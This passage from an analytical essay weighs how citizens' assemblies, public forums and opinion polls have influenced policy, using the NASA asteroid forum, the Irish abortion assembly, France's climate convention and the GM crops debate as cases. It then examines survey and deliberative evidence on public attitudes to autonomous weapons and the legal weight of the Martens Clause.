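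This evidence suggests that the forum reassured managers who were already leaning towards the boulder option, and that NASA would probably have chosen it anyway. Johnson's remark is the only evidence that the forum had more influence than this, and it came about eight years after the event. Memories of the forum seem to have become neater with time. One participant recalls every table saying that it wanted NASA to defend the planet, but the votes favoured various international arrangements.

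Kaplan and colleagues also claim that the forum helped to create NASA's planetary defence office, citing a NASA official who said so at a public event in 2018. But there is a strong rival explanation. JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016) traces the idea to an advisory task force in 2010 and also cites a critical 2014 report by NASA's inspector general. The task force had even proposed the office's name, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office*. Public enthusiasm may have helped the idea along, but the idea was already four years old when the forum met in Phoenix.

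Cowing (2015) fiercely criticized the forum in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made*, complaining that the advice came too late and that participants had seen only NASA's side. He was mostly wrong about the timing, and he added an update saying that early results had apparently reached the agency before it chose. His other complaint is harder to dismiss, because Congress and many planetary scientists doubted that the mission was worth flying, yet participants were not offered the option of cancelling it. Kessler confirms that his team wanted to discuss "how" to capture an asteroid and avoid "why".

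*Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward* (Torres and Fowler, 2022) explains this caution through interviews with five NASA staff and seven ECAST members. NASA's leaders worried that the public might ask for something different from what the White House and Congress had already approved. The staff who wanted the forum therefore met senior managers one at a time, leaving the most likely opponents until last, and announced the event quietly to avoid alarming the communications office. They also chose a type of agreement that kept NASA involved in the design, which one of them said "gave us the ability to control it". If these supporters had insisted on asking the public whether to fly the mission, there would probably have been no forum.

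The forum did badly by the third measure. The government cancelled the asteroid initiative in 2017, and NASA had not held another such exercise by the time Farooque and Kessler wrote. Kessler thinks the first one happened because his programme had a budget, support from the top and an instruction to try unusual partners. He argues that technical organisations need an office or team with the resources to champion such work over the long term.

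### Ireland, France and Britain

Ireland offers the strongest evidence that lay deliberation can influence policy. From 1983 its constitution gave a fetus a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, selected to reflect the population and chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaign groups and women who had faced the decision, and received about 13,000 written submissions. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a gestational limit.

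Few senior politicians had proposed anything so permissive. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, held its own hearings, and in December 2017 backed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government published a draft law along those lines before the May 2018 referendum, in which 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

The assembly probably didn't change many voters' minds. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said their view had been the same for five years. The assembly seems to have mattered more to politicians. Before it met, they argued mostly about exceptions, such as pregnancies after rape. Afterwards they argued about abortion on request, and members of parliament could say that 99 ordinary people had studied the matter and gone further than they had. Ireland would very likely have relaxed its law at some point, but without the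 assembly it might well have done so later and by less.

After protests against a fuel tax, French President Emmanuel Macron's government asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. The Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, cost more than €5 million and produced 149 proposals. Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. He rejected three almost at once, and ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted intact, while ministers said they had acted on most of them. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how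 it had acted on their proposals.

One proposal shows how hard it is to count the convention's effects on policy. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. The climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. Ministers had already imposed that limit on Air France in the spring of 2020, as a condition of rescuing the company, before the convention delivered its report. The citizens may have helped extend the limit to all airlines, but they didn't propose the figure of two and a half hours.

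In Britain's debate on genetically modified crops, the public got the result it asked for, but more or less by accident. The debate, *GM Nation?*, ran for six weeks in the summer of 2003 and cost roughly half a million pounds. Organisers estimated that it involved 675 meetings, and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted such crops grown in the country. Anyone could attend the meetings, and opponents of the crops had the strongest motive to go. As a check, the organisers recruited 77 members of the public, who met in small groups twice, two weeks apart. They started out less hostile than the people at the open meetings, though many grew more wary as they learned about the subject. Independent evaluators later concluded that the debate had overstated how firmly the public was opposed.

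Ministers replied in March 2004. They refused to allow modified beet and oilseed rape, because field trials had found that the way farmers managed these crops harmed wildlife, and they approved one modified maize in principle, with conditions. The trial results had come out three months after the debate closed, so the public had argued without the most important evidence. Three weeks after the ministers' reply, the maize's manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew it and said that the conditions made it uneconomic. Farmers grew no modified crops commercially, which was the outcome most respondents had wanted. A researcher who compared the questionnaire answers with what farmers grew would count this as full congruence, but the government had turned down the main demand and a company had then changed its plans. Public hostility may have made the conditions stricter, but it was already well known before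 the debate began.

### What larger counts add

Researchers tend to write case studies about processes where something interesting happened, so it helps to look at larger sets. The OECD's 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* drew on nearly 300 deliberative processes, but had information on what happened to the recommendations for only 55. In about three-quarters of those 55, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about a tenth they had carried out none. These results are probably better than those for the full set, because organisers are more likely to track recommendations and report on them to the OECD when things have gone well. The figures also measure only whether authorities did what was recommended, not whether they would have done it anyway, so a city could score 100% by convening a panel on a park it already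 intended to build.

In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith, Galais and Alarcón followed 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain, only some of which used anything like a lottery. Proposals were more likely to be adopted if they were cheap, left existing policy alone or already had support inside the local government. Well-run processes also had a somewhat better record, but the character of the proposal mattered more. This makes the number of adopted proposals a questionable measure of influence, because officials often adopt the ones that would have needed the least help.

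The most recent review, *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025), deals with climate and energy. Researchers at the London School of Economics and Dublin City University reviewed 121 articles and added case studies from Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. They stress the importance of strong political commitment, close ties between the mini-public and policymakers, and a clear purpose for the exercise. They also found gaps in the research, including on whether mini-publics make governments more accountable.

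### Who picks the question, and who picks the answers?

Critics of mini-publics say that a sponsor can control one in two ways, by choosing the question and by taking only the advice it likes. The NASA forum is a fair example of the first and the Spanish study of the second. Boussaguet, whose work Jacquet and Van der Does review, concludes that the European Union's participatory exercises served to make policy look open and left the main decisions unchanged.

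One reply is to let citizens shape the question. For this reason, after the asteroid forum, ECAST began holding its unbriefed discussion groups and letting participants say that a technology should not go ahead. In 2017 a group of Harvard scientists asked the network to run a deliberation about their planned experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. ECAST feared becoming a means of winning acceptance for the experiment, so it instead ran a broader, foundation-funded project on whether and how anyone should do such research. Kaplan and colleagues think this made the exercise more legitimate but less useful, since no particular official was waiting for the answer. They could not trace any effect on a decision.

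In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and explain any that it rejects. This removes much of the sponsor's control over the question. But the region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and no army, and a defence ministry seems unlikely to accept the same arrangement.

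Another reply is that politicians ought to be selective because, unlike a panel, they answer to voters. Landa and Pevnick, also cited in Jacquet and Van der Does's review, argue that mini-publics should only advise, because members might follow their own interests or be influenced by the officials who organise the sessions. If they are right, a responsible minister should pick among recommendations, and the abuse lies in doing so silently or in presenting the chosen items as the will of the people. Publishing reasons for each rejection would deal with most of this, but not with a sponsor who chose a harmless question in the first place.

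A government may also lose more support by ignoring a panel than by never convening one. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere ran an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some respondents read about a decision politicians had made in the usual way, and others about one made after consulting a mini-public. Compared with the usual process, political support tended to be higher when the government adopted all the mini-public's recommendations and lower when it adopted none. The respondents were reacting to a short description, and nobody knows how long such reactions last. Still, the result gives a ministry that has already made its decision a reason not to convene a panel.

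### The conditions that went with influence

People who run these exercises tend to name the same conditions for success: the sponsor should have the power to decide, the decision should still be open, the results should arrive before it is made, and someone should have to respond. Kaplan and colleagues found their results most useful when a project had a direct link to a policy decision and a strong champion inside the agency. *Boundary-Pushing Citizen Engagement*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that a forum organised entirely from outside might never have found an audience within NASA.

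| Case | Could the sponsor decide? | Was the decision open? | Did results come in time? | Did anyone have to respond? | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2014 | Yes | Only between two designs | Yes | No | Small |
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | Parliament could put the question to voters | Yes | Yes | Yes, a committee and the government | Large |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | For some measures; others needed parliament | Partly | Yes | By the president's promise | Moderate |
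| Britain, GM crops, 2003 | Partly, within EU rules | Critics doubted it | Yes, though before the trial results | By ministers' promise | Small |

These four cases support the list only weakly. In all of them, results arrived before the decision, so they can't show that timing matters. In three, the sponsor had to respond or had promised to, but the deliberation's influence ranged from the largest of the four to one of the smallest. Openness fits best, as Ireland had the most open decision and the most influence. But it is hard to judge how open a decision was without looking at its outcome, and the ratings in the last column are judgments that another reader might dispute.

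ECAST's own projects make a slightly better comparison, because the same network used much the same method each time. NASA officials had a decision to make and looked at the results. A regional transport council in Buffalo, New York, put its own resources into a forum on automated vehicles and used what residents said in its planning. A climate resilience project involved 489 people in eight cities but left it to local authorities to use the results, and many did not. A new administration cancelled all five forums that the Department of Energy had planned on nuclear waste. This pattern suggests that having a sponsor with a decision to make is important, but it comes from only a handful of projects, and the people who ran them judged the outcomes.

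Nobody has tested the conditions separately, and doing so would be difficult. A government that consults the public before it has decided usually wants to hear the answer, and would probably be readier to listen whatever the rules on responding. Its willingness to listen may therefore explain some of the influence that researchers credit to the design of the consultation.

Ireland has since used the same format and got a different result. An assembly on gender equality, again with 99 citizens and an independent chair, recommended in 2021 that the constitution should recognise families not based on marriage and oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, as it had with abortion. The government then weakened the duty on care, so that the state would only "strive" to support care within families, and called a referendum. In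 March 2024 about 68% of voters rejected the change on families and 74% rejected the one on care.

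## What do opinion polls on autonomous weapons show, and do they carry legal weight?

The Irish referendums of 2024 showed that voters can reject changes that began in a citizens' assembly, so the views of people who never sit on a panel matter for autonomous weapons. Polls of those views appear to conflict. In surveys funded by the Stop Killer Robots campaign, about six in ten respondents opposed these weapons. In early 2026, respondents in eight of nine countries rated such a weapon, on average, as more appropriate than not. Campaigners also argue that public opposition has legal force because the law of war refers to "the dictates of public conscience". To judge that argument, we need to know what the polls measured.

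### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The 2026 figures come from a survey by Jungherr and colleagues. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between late January and early March, with 1,000 adults in each of the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is neutral. The table gives average ratings for four of the countries and a simple average across all nine.

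| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
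| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

Ratings fall by about a third of a point over the first five rows and by a further 0.4 in the last. People in every country objected most to the autonomous system, but they hardly objected to software that picks targets for air strikes, which they rated about the same as drones that jam radios. The public seems fairly comfortable as long as a person remains formally in charge, so these ratings offer little support to anyone who worries about an officer approving sixty proposed targets in an hour.

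The British average for the autonomous system is the only one below 4, and the gap is small enough that it could be sampling error. Britons were divided rather than lukewarm about this use, since they disagreed with one another more about it than about any other.

The same respondents agreed strongly that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 6.13 in the UK and 6.05 in the US. China had the lowest average, at 5.49. Read literally, that principle rules out the system in the last row of the table. Some respondents may have reasoned that whoever switches on a defence system controls it, or that destroying "enemy units" is different from hunting individual people. Others probably liked both the principle and the idea of a useful machine. A facilitator could have asked respondents which explanation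 applied to them.

Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Among otherwise similar people, each extra point on the scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Hawkishness, meaning a readiness to accept military force, came second at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous system, but the association with perceived benefits was about four times as strong. If belief in AI's benefits increases support for military uses, public resistance to autonomous weapons could weaken simply because people come to like the AI they use at work. However, the survey took place at a single time, so it cannot establish whether one attitude causes the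 other.

People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it, or may simply see AI as powerful. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything, which would also explain why respondents who condemned autonomous weapons rated the non-lethal uses very slightly higher than others did.

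The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of the wars driving their development. It didn't cover India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey or Estonia either, though researchers have studied attitudes there separately. Comparisons between countries are approximate, because tests suggested that people with the same view may choose different numbers in different countries. Some of China's lead over the UK may therefore come from how people use the scale. Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support.

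Missing ratings probably matter more. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who gave no rating tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle. The table's averages exclude them, so the public is probably a little less accepting than the table suggests. The last item also describes a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition would have more influence if the question described an offensive one.

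### The campaign polls

Ipsos also ran the polls for Stop Killer Robots, so different pollsters do not explain the contrast. In December 2020 it asked people in 28 countries how they felt about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, reports that 62% opposed their use, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure (*Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong*, 2021). Two years earlier, 61% had opposed it and 22% had supported it across 26 countries (Human Rights Watch, 2019), and Ipsos (2019) put opposition in 2017 at 56%. The set of countries changed between polls, so the apparent rise in opposition may not reflect a change in opinion.

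A campaign that pays for a poll has an interest in the result, but an independent survey in the United States found much the same thing. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% of the whole sample who were "strongly opposed", and that 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

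These percentages are hard to compare with the 2026 ratings because Jungherr and colleagues published averages, not the share of people on each side. An American average of 4.31 could include a large minority who reject the weapon outright. The questions also differ. The campaign polls asked about a whole class of weapons and gave no reason for using them, while the 2026 survey described a defence system in use against an enemy on a battlefield. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which happened between the campaign polls and the 2026 survey, may have made Europeans more willing to accept such systems. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the war.

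### How context moves the answers

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. The best-known example is Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Among Americans given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose in groups told that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition meant these weapons violated the public conscience.

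Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, replied that leading questions bias the answers. Horowitz had tested scenarios that favoured the weapons and none in which they went out of control or killed civilians. Carpenter cited Sarah Kreps's finding that polls overstated support for drone strikes because their questions presented the strikes as legal and effective. Support fell when Kreps removed those assumptions, and fell further when she mentioned civilian casualties. Carpenter also noted that half of Horowitz's respondents stayed opposed even after the favourable scenarios, though this is hard to reconcile with the 48% who were opposed at the start.

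Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he wanted to learn how opinion would change once politicians began to argue about the weapons, not to measure it in isolation. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others, and he left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. He also warned that many respondents may have no settled view and may make one up when asked, and that someone who dislikes all weapons will dislike autonomous ones too.

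Carpenter seems right about how to measure current opinion, and Horowitz about how long that measurement is likely to stay accurate. A defence minister who wants these weapons will argue for them rather than describe them neutrally. But Horowitz's experiment tested only one side's arguments, so it doesn't show how much a well-publicised accident would increase opposition.

In a later study, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested which facts matter most. They had 999 Americans read about a UN-approved operation against insurgents and choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. They varied each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target and whether officers would be held responsible for civilian deaths. Respondents were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but many switched to it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify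 a target. Holding officers responsible made no detectable difference. The study found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition.

The finding about errors seems to hold across countries. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and found that information about the risk of error affected people's views similarly in all four. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey.

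*Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey 2026) offers a better explanation of these results than shallow opposition. Horowitz and Maxey sort people's reasons by whether they are moral convictions and whether they concern what the weapon is or what it does. A man who thinks no machine should ever kill a human being objects morally to what the weapon is, and test results will not change his mind. A woman who thinks it wrong to put more civilians in danger also objects morally, but she might change her mind if the weapon proved safer. A third person may just expect the weapon to break down. Using two national surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey find that moral conviction is common, that opponents have mixed reasons, and that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially on whether civilians are protected.

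In the campaign's own 2020 poll, 62% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report that about 53% of these opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. Because the opponents had different concerns, a government could try to divide them. Better law could win over some of those concerned about accountability, and better engineering could win over some of those worried about failures.

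Most respondents in a Japanese study did not oppose using autonomous weapons. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people to imagine that they were decision-makers in a country fighting in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would mean 10 casualties among their own troops, 100 among enemy combatants and 100 among enemy civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would mean no casualties on their own side and a total of 100 among enemy combatants and civilians. In this scenario, 48.8% would use the weapons, 24.0% would not, and the rest found it hard to decide. When the scenario was defending Japan, 58.4% would use them.

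Arai and Matsumoto infer that public attitudes have shifted from negative to rather positive, but the scenario alone is enough to explain the result, since using the weapons would halve the enemy's casualties and eliminate one's own. More surprisingly, almost a quarter of respondents still refused, and nearly half of them said that it was against human dignity for machines to kill and injure people. Dignity seems to have mattered more, at least in this group, than it did in the American experiment.

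The Japanese study also compared autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones. In the same scenario, 57.1% of respondents would use the remote weapons, only about eight points more than would use the autonomous ones. Much of the resistance may therefore have been to unmanned weapons, or to attacking at all, and only a small part to the lack of a human decision. This supports Horowitz's warning that poll results mix views on autonomy with views on weapons.

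### What a poll leaves out

A poll seldom shows whether people understood what they were judging. In the Japanese study, 37% said that using the autonomous weapons would increase civilian casualties in the enemy country. The scenario ruled this out, because it put total enemy casualties at 100 if autonomous weapons were used and civilian casualties alone at 100 if soldiers were sent. These respondents may have been thinking of autonomous weapons in general, or they may not have believed the scenario. The researchers had already discarded 755 of 1,200 responses in checks on quality and comprehension, so these respondents were not careless by the usual standards.

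Polls also don't show whether a view would survive a counter-argument. The experiments come closest, but they typically give people one new fact and record their answer straight away, whereas in politics people also hear replies. Someone who has just read that the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes has not heard an engineer explain that the figure comes from clear weather, or a soldier describe what a remote pilot can see when the signal is jammed. Hearing them might or might not move her back towards her first opinion.

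It is hard to learn from a poll what people would give up for a ban. The campaign polls mentioned no drawbacks, so respondents could oppose autonomous weapons without accepting that some soldiers might die as a result. The Japanese scenario did include a drawback, but it was extreme, and the exact casualties on each side were known in advance. Neither kind of question would settle whether a drone that loses its link may finish its attack, or how many missed trucks people would accept in exchange for grounding it.

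Some researchers ask better questions, but the field still relies heavily on questionnaires. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys and another 12% used survey experiments. More than a quarter of the publications dealt with the United States. Exercises in which people discuss autonomous weapons together, such as a design exercise in Australia, are much rarer.

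### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, so he proposed wording to cover whatever the treaty left out. The modern version is in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty rule applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The United States has not joined that protocol, but it is a party to the CCW, whose preamble contains similar wording.

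Campaigners base a legal argument on the Martens Clause's reference to "the dictates of public conscience." They argue that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, and that states should ban these weapons because worldwide opposition shows what the public conscience demands. Human Rights Watch writes that growing opposition "from various quarters" shows how the public conscience supports banning weapons that lack meaningful human control. It counts scientists, religious leaders and governments as well as poll respondents, so the argument doesn't depend on any single survey.

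Lawyers disagree about what the clause can do. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still binds states when a treaty does not cover an issue, and public conscience has no legal force of its own. On a moderate reading, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes in a 2017 essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the clause can help to interpret existing treaties but cannot by itself support a specific prohibition. On a broad reading, public conscience is a source of law and could make a weapon illegal even without a treaty.

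Only the broad reading of the Martens Clause gives the campaigners a ban. Under that reading, the clause might prohibit autonomous weapons before they exist. The older rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, and on proportionate harm, require some analysis of how a particular weapon works and what it does, as Evans points out in the Hofstra Law Review. Even so, Evans calls the clause a "tenuous but discernible" threat to autonomous weapons. Smith (2019), in *Challenges in Identifying Binding Martens Clause Rules*, studied the clause as a way of protecting the environment in civil wars and similarly found that it could turn popular feeling into legal protection, but that it is difficult to say which rules the public conscience dictates.

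The nearest precedent suggests that polls would not be enough to establish a legal ban. In the 1990s, campaigners sent the International Court of Justice millions of signatures against nuclear weapons as evidence of the public conscience. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court affirmed that the Martens Clause applied and praised it as a means of dealing with new military technology. But it did not find nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance, and it left open whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. Since the court did not derive a complete ban from the clause even for weapons that can destroy a city, it seems unlikely to derive one for drones on the basis of an online poll.

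The clause has more practical influence earlier in the process. The *AWS Legal Review Series*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes how government lawyers might review an autonomous weapon. They look first for specific prohibitions in treaties and custom, then for general ones. They consider the public conscience at the final stage of the review, along with policy and other matters that are not strictly legal. A reviewer could mention a poll there, but would be unlikely to reject a weapon because of it.

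Negotiators have more freedom than reviewers to act on public opinion. In 1995, CCW members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Supporters of the ban had appealed to the public conscience, which helped persuade governments to adopt it, but it was the ban that made the weapons illegal. The Human Rights Watch argument is likewise much stronger as a reason for states to negotiate a ban, which requires only that governments care what people think, than as a claim that autonomous weapons are already illegal. That claim requires agreement on the broad reading of the clause and on how to determine the public conscience, and there is no agreement on either.

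### Is public opinion the same as public conscience?

Carpenter's main objection to Horowitz was that he had measured support for the weapons, which people can favour for practical reasons even when their consciences object. Similarly, some people will endorse torture in a ticking-bomb scenario. She notes that such scenarios swayed some respondents, but a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush years. In her view, conscience restrains people when it conflicts with their interests, so researchers have to ask respondents for their reasons as well as their answers.

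In 2013, Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words. Supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect their own country's forces, and few mentioned civilians. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, along with some fears about robots getting out of control. Carpenter concludes that opinion may be split but that the public conscience clearly favours caution. According to an analysis of open-ended answers in Good Authority, both camps put saving lives first, which makes the division between practical and moral reasons less clear. A parent who supports the weapons because she wants her son in the army to come home alive surely has a moral reason as well as a practical one.

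Horowitz similarly argues that the clause does not limit conscience to moral principles, and that weighing consequences can be a moral activity. He accepts the argument by Peter Asaro, another scholar of autonomous weapons, that public attitudes are only one part of the public conscience. He also thinks that anyone who claims to speak for humanity should meet a high standard of proof. That standard seems fair to both sides, and it would apply equally to a government that cited the Japanese results as evidence that the public conscience approves.

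Some evidence suggests that people can be averse to a weapon for reasons beyond the number of deaths it would cause. *Too Brutal for War*, a study in the Journal of Peace Research, asked Americans to judge strikes that varied in the weapon used, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success. Respondents had a clear ranking of weapon types and were willing to make notable sacrifices to avoid the ones they disliked. The study covered nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, cyber and conventional weapons but not autonomous ones, so it remains uncertain whether autonomous weapons belong in that ranking.

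One reply to the objection is that the clause should give ordinary people some say, even if polls are an imperfect way to provide it. Millar and Moon, who both worked with a group that polls the public about robots, argue in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that the clause explicitly makes room for this. If governments dismiss every poll as mere opinion, they must decide for themselves what the public conscience is, which would make the phrase meaningless. This is a reason to find better evidence, but it does not make the existing polls any better.

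### Would deliberated views be better evidence?

Deliberation seems a clear improvement on polling. Conscience suggests a judgment that someone has thought about and would stand by, and a panel gives people time to reach one. Members who believe that machines must never make life-and-death decisions, but approve of a defence system that does so, would have to reconcile the two views. Someone would correct them if they misread the casualty figures. They would give reasons, so a lawyer could tell whether they objected to the killing itself or only expected the machine to fail. If they still rejected the weapon after hearing the best case for it, their refusal would deserve more weight than a poll answer given in half a minute.

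Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz also applies to panels. If one sentence about protecting troops can bias a survey answer, so can a briefing book. Opening the book with the finding that people accept a drone with slightly fewer errors would probably make the panel more favourable to autonomous weapons, while opening with the Patriot air defence system, which has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, might make it less favourable. Unlike survey respondents, panel members can question witnesses from both sides, which should reduce the bias, although the organisers still choose the witnesses.

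People also disagree more fundamentally about what conscience is. Someone who thinks of it as immediate revulsion, like most people's reaction to poison gas, may see deliberation as a way of talking people out of it. They would trust unprompted answers more than considered ones, which they would see as contaminated by expert argument. This objection would be more serious for a panel on torture, but it seems wrong for autonomous weapons, since most people have never seen one and their first reaction may owe more to films than to reality.

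The "public" part of "public conscience" is harder for a panel to satisfy. A hundred Americans who have spent four weekends on the subject can show what other Americans might think after doing the same, but not what the American public thinks now, let alone what people in 28 countries think. The Irish votes of 2024 show how large the gap between a panel and the public can be. A panel's report also has no more legal standing than a poll, because no treaty sets out how to establish the public conscience.

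Deliberated views would therefore be better evidence of what people's objections are and how firmly they hold them, but worse evidence of how many people share them. To get both kinds of evidence, a researcher could hold panels in several countries, use briefing material that both Human Rights Watch and a defence ministry had approved, and then poll the wider public on the rules the panels proposed. Diplomats would have much stronger evidence of a public conscience than the 62% figure if panels in Brazil, Germany and the United States all refused to let machines choose human targets, even after learning that the machines made fewer mistakes, and most of the wider public agreed. Campaigners who supported such a test would risk the panels deciding that some of these weapons are acceptable.

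## What happens when people discuss autonomous weapons or have to make trade-offs?

No one has asked panels in several countries to agree on rules for autonomous weapons and then polled the public on the results. The closest evidence comes from three smaller exercises. British teenagers discussed the weapons in groups, Australians designed two autonomous systems on a fixed budget, and a dozen experts ranked options for what such a weapon might do, discussed them and ranked them again. In all three, people's views on human control depended on details that pollsters usually leave out.

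### British teenagers and the off switch

*When AI goes to war* (Perez Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov, 2017) describes two "youth juries", each with 15 people aged 16 or 17. The researchers gave the jurors invented news reports as evidence and asked them to treat the reports as real. In one report, Islamic State was using armed drones near Aleppo that chose their own targets, were hard to call off, and attacked even when civilians were used as human shields. In the other, the Ukrainian army had driven separatists out of a town with the help of humanoid robots. Ukraine had suffered almost no casualties, the robots had helped to evacuate civilians, and a private said that a robot had saved his life. But the robots had no clear legal status, and observers feared that Russia would escalate.

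The jurors treated human control as a condition for developing such weapons, but they disagreed about whether people could keep it. One said that people could simply turn a robot off. Another replied that a machine that learns might learn to turn itself back on. The first juror then proposed putting the switch somewhere else, in a control room. Someone objected that the person in the control room might behave like a dictator, in which case it could be better to leave the robot in charge of itself. Some of the jurors' technical assumptions are doubtful, but they had moved from wanting human control to discussing which human should have it, an issue that polls rarely cover.

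Most jurors thought people should always be held accountable for what the robots did. They mainly blamed engineers and programmers, though some named governments and whoever deployed the weapons. One said a fully autonomous robot would itself be responsible, but added that you can't really take a robot to court.

The jurors were more pessimistic about rules. Some wanted the United Nations to regulate the weapons because every country would have a say. One suggested limiting each country to a proportionate number of weapons but didn't expect it to happen. Others thought that whichever country wrote the rules would write them to its own advantage, and that groups like Islamic State would ignore them. One juror pointed out that an army could buy a robot programmed to obey the Geneva Conventions and delete those lines of code, which is a good objection to any safeguard that exists only in software.

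The researchers report a clear verdict that the risks outweigh the benefits, but also say that the jurors reached no firm moral consensus. The transcripts fit the second description better. The jurors broadly agreed that the weapons were dangerous, but not on whether to forbid them. One would have told regulators not to use them at all, because companies had released phones that blew up and could hardly be trusted with machines that kill. Another thought it logical to send a robot instead of a person, because only the robot can be replaced.

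The material steered the jurors to some extent. The Aleppo report described drones that nobody could easily stop, and the facilitator, who co-wrote the paper, raised the possibility that drones might be uncontrollable, fail or be hacked. The jurors' worries about control and hacking were therefore not spontaneous. Another recurring idea was that robots would try to destroy humanity. Perez Vallejos and colleagues say that nobody prompted it, and they attribute it to stories from *Frankenstein* to *Ex Machina*. But a group that has just discussed uncontrollable drones is probably quicker to think of a robot uprising, even though the two ideas are different.

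Adults who had not read about these invented battles expressed similar fears. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) reports on online focus groups held in May 2022 with 20 members of the British public. Participants wanted people to make the critical decisions, and one asked who would be accountable if an AI bombed a compound that turned out to be a school. They were more comfortable with bomb disposal, early warning and data analysis than with lethal uses. Some hoped the technology would not "go rogue", and several said their ideas came from films. The teenagers' fears therefore seem to come partly from the wider culture as well as from the scenarios.

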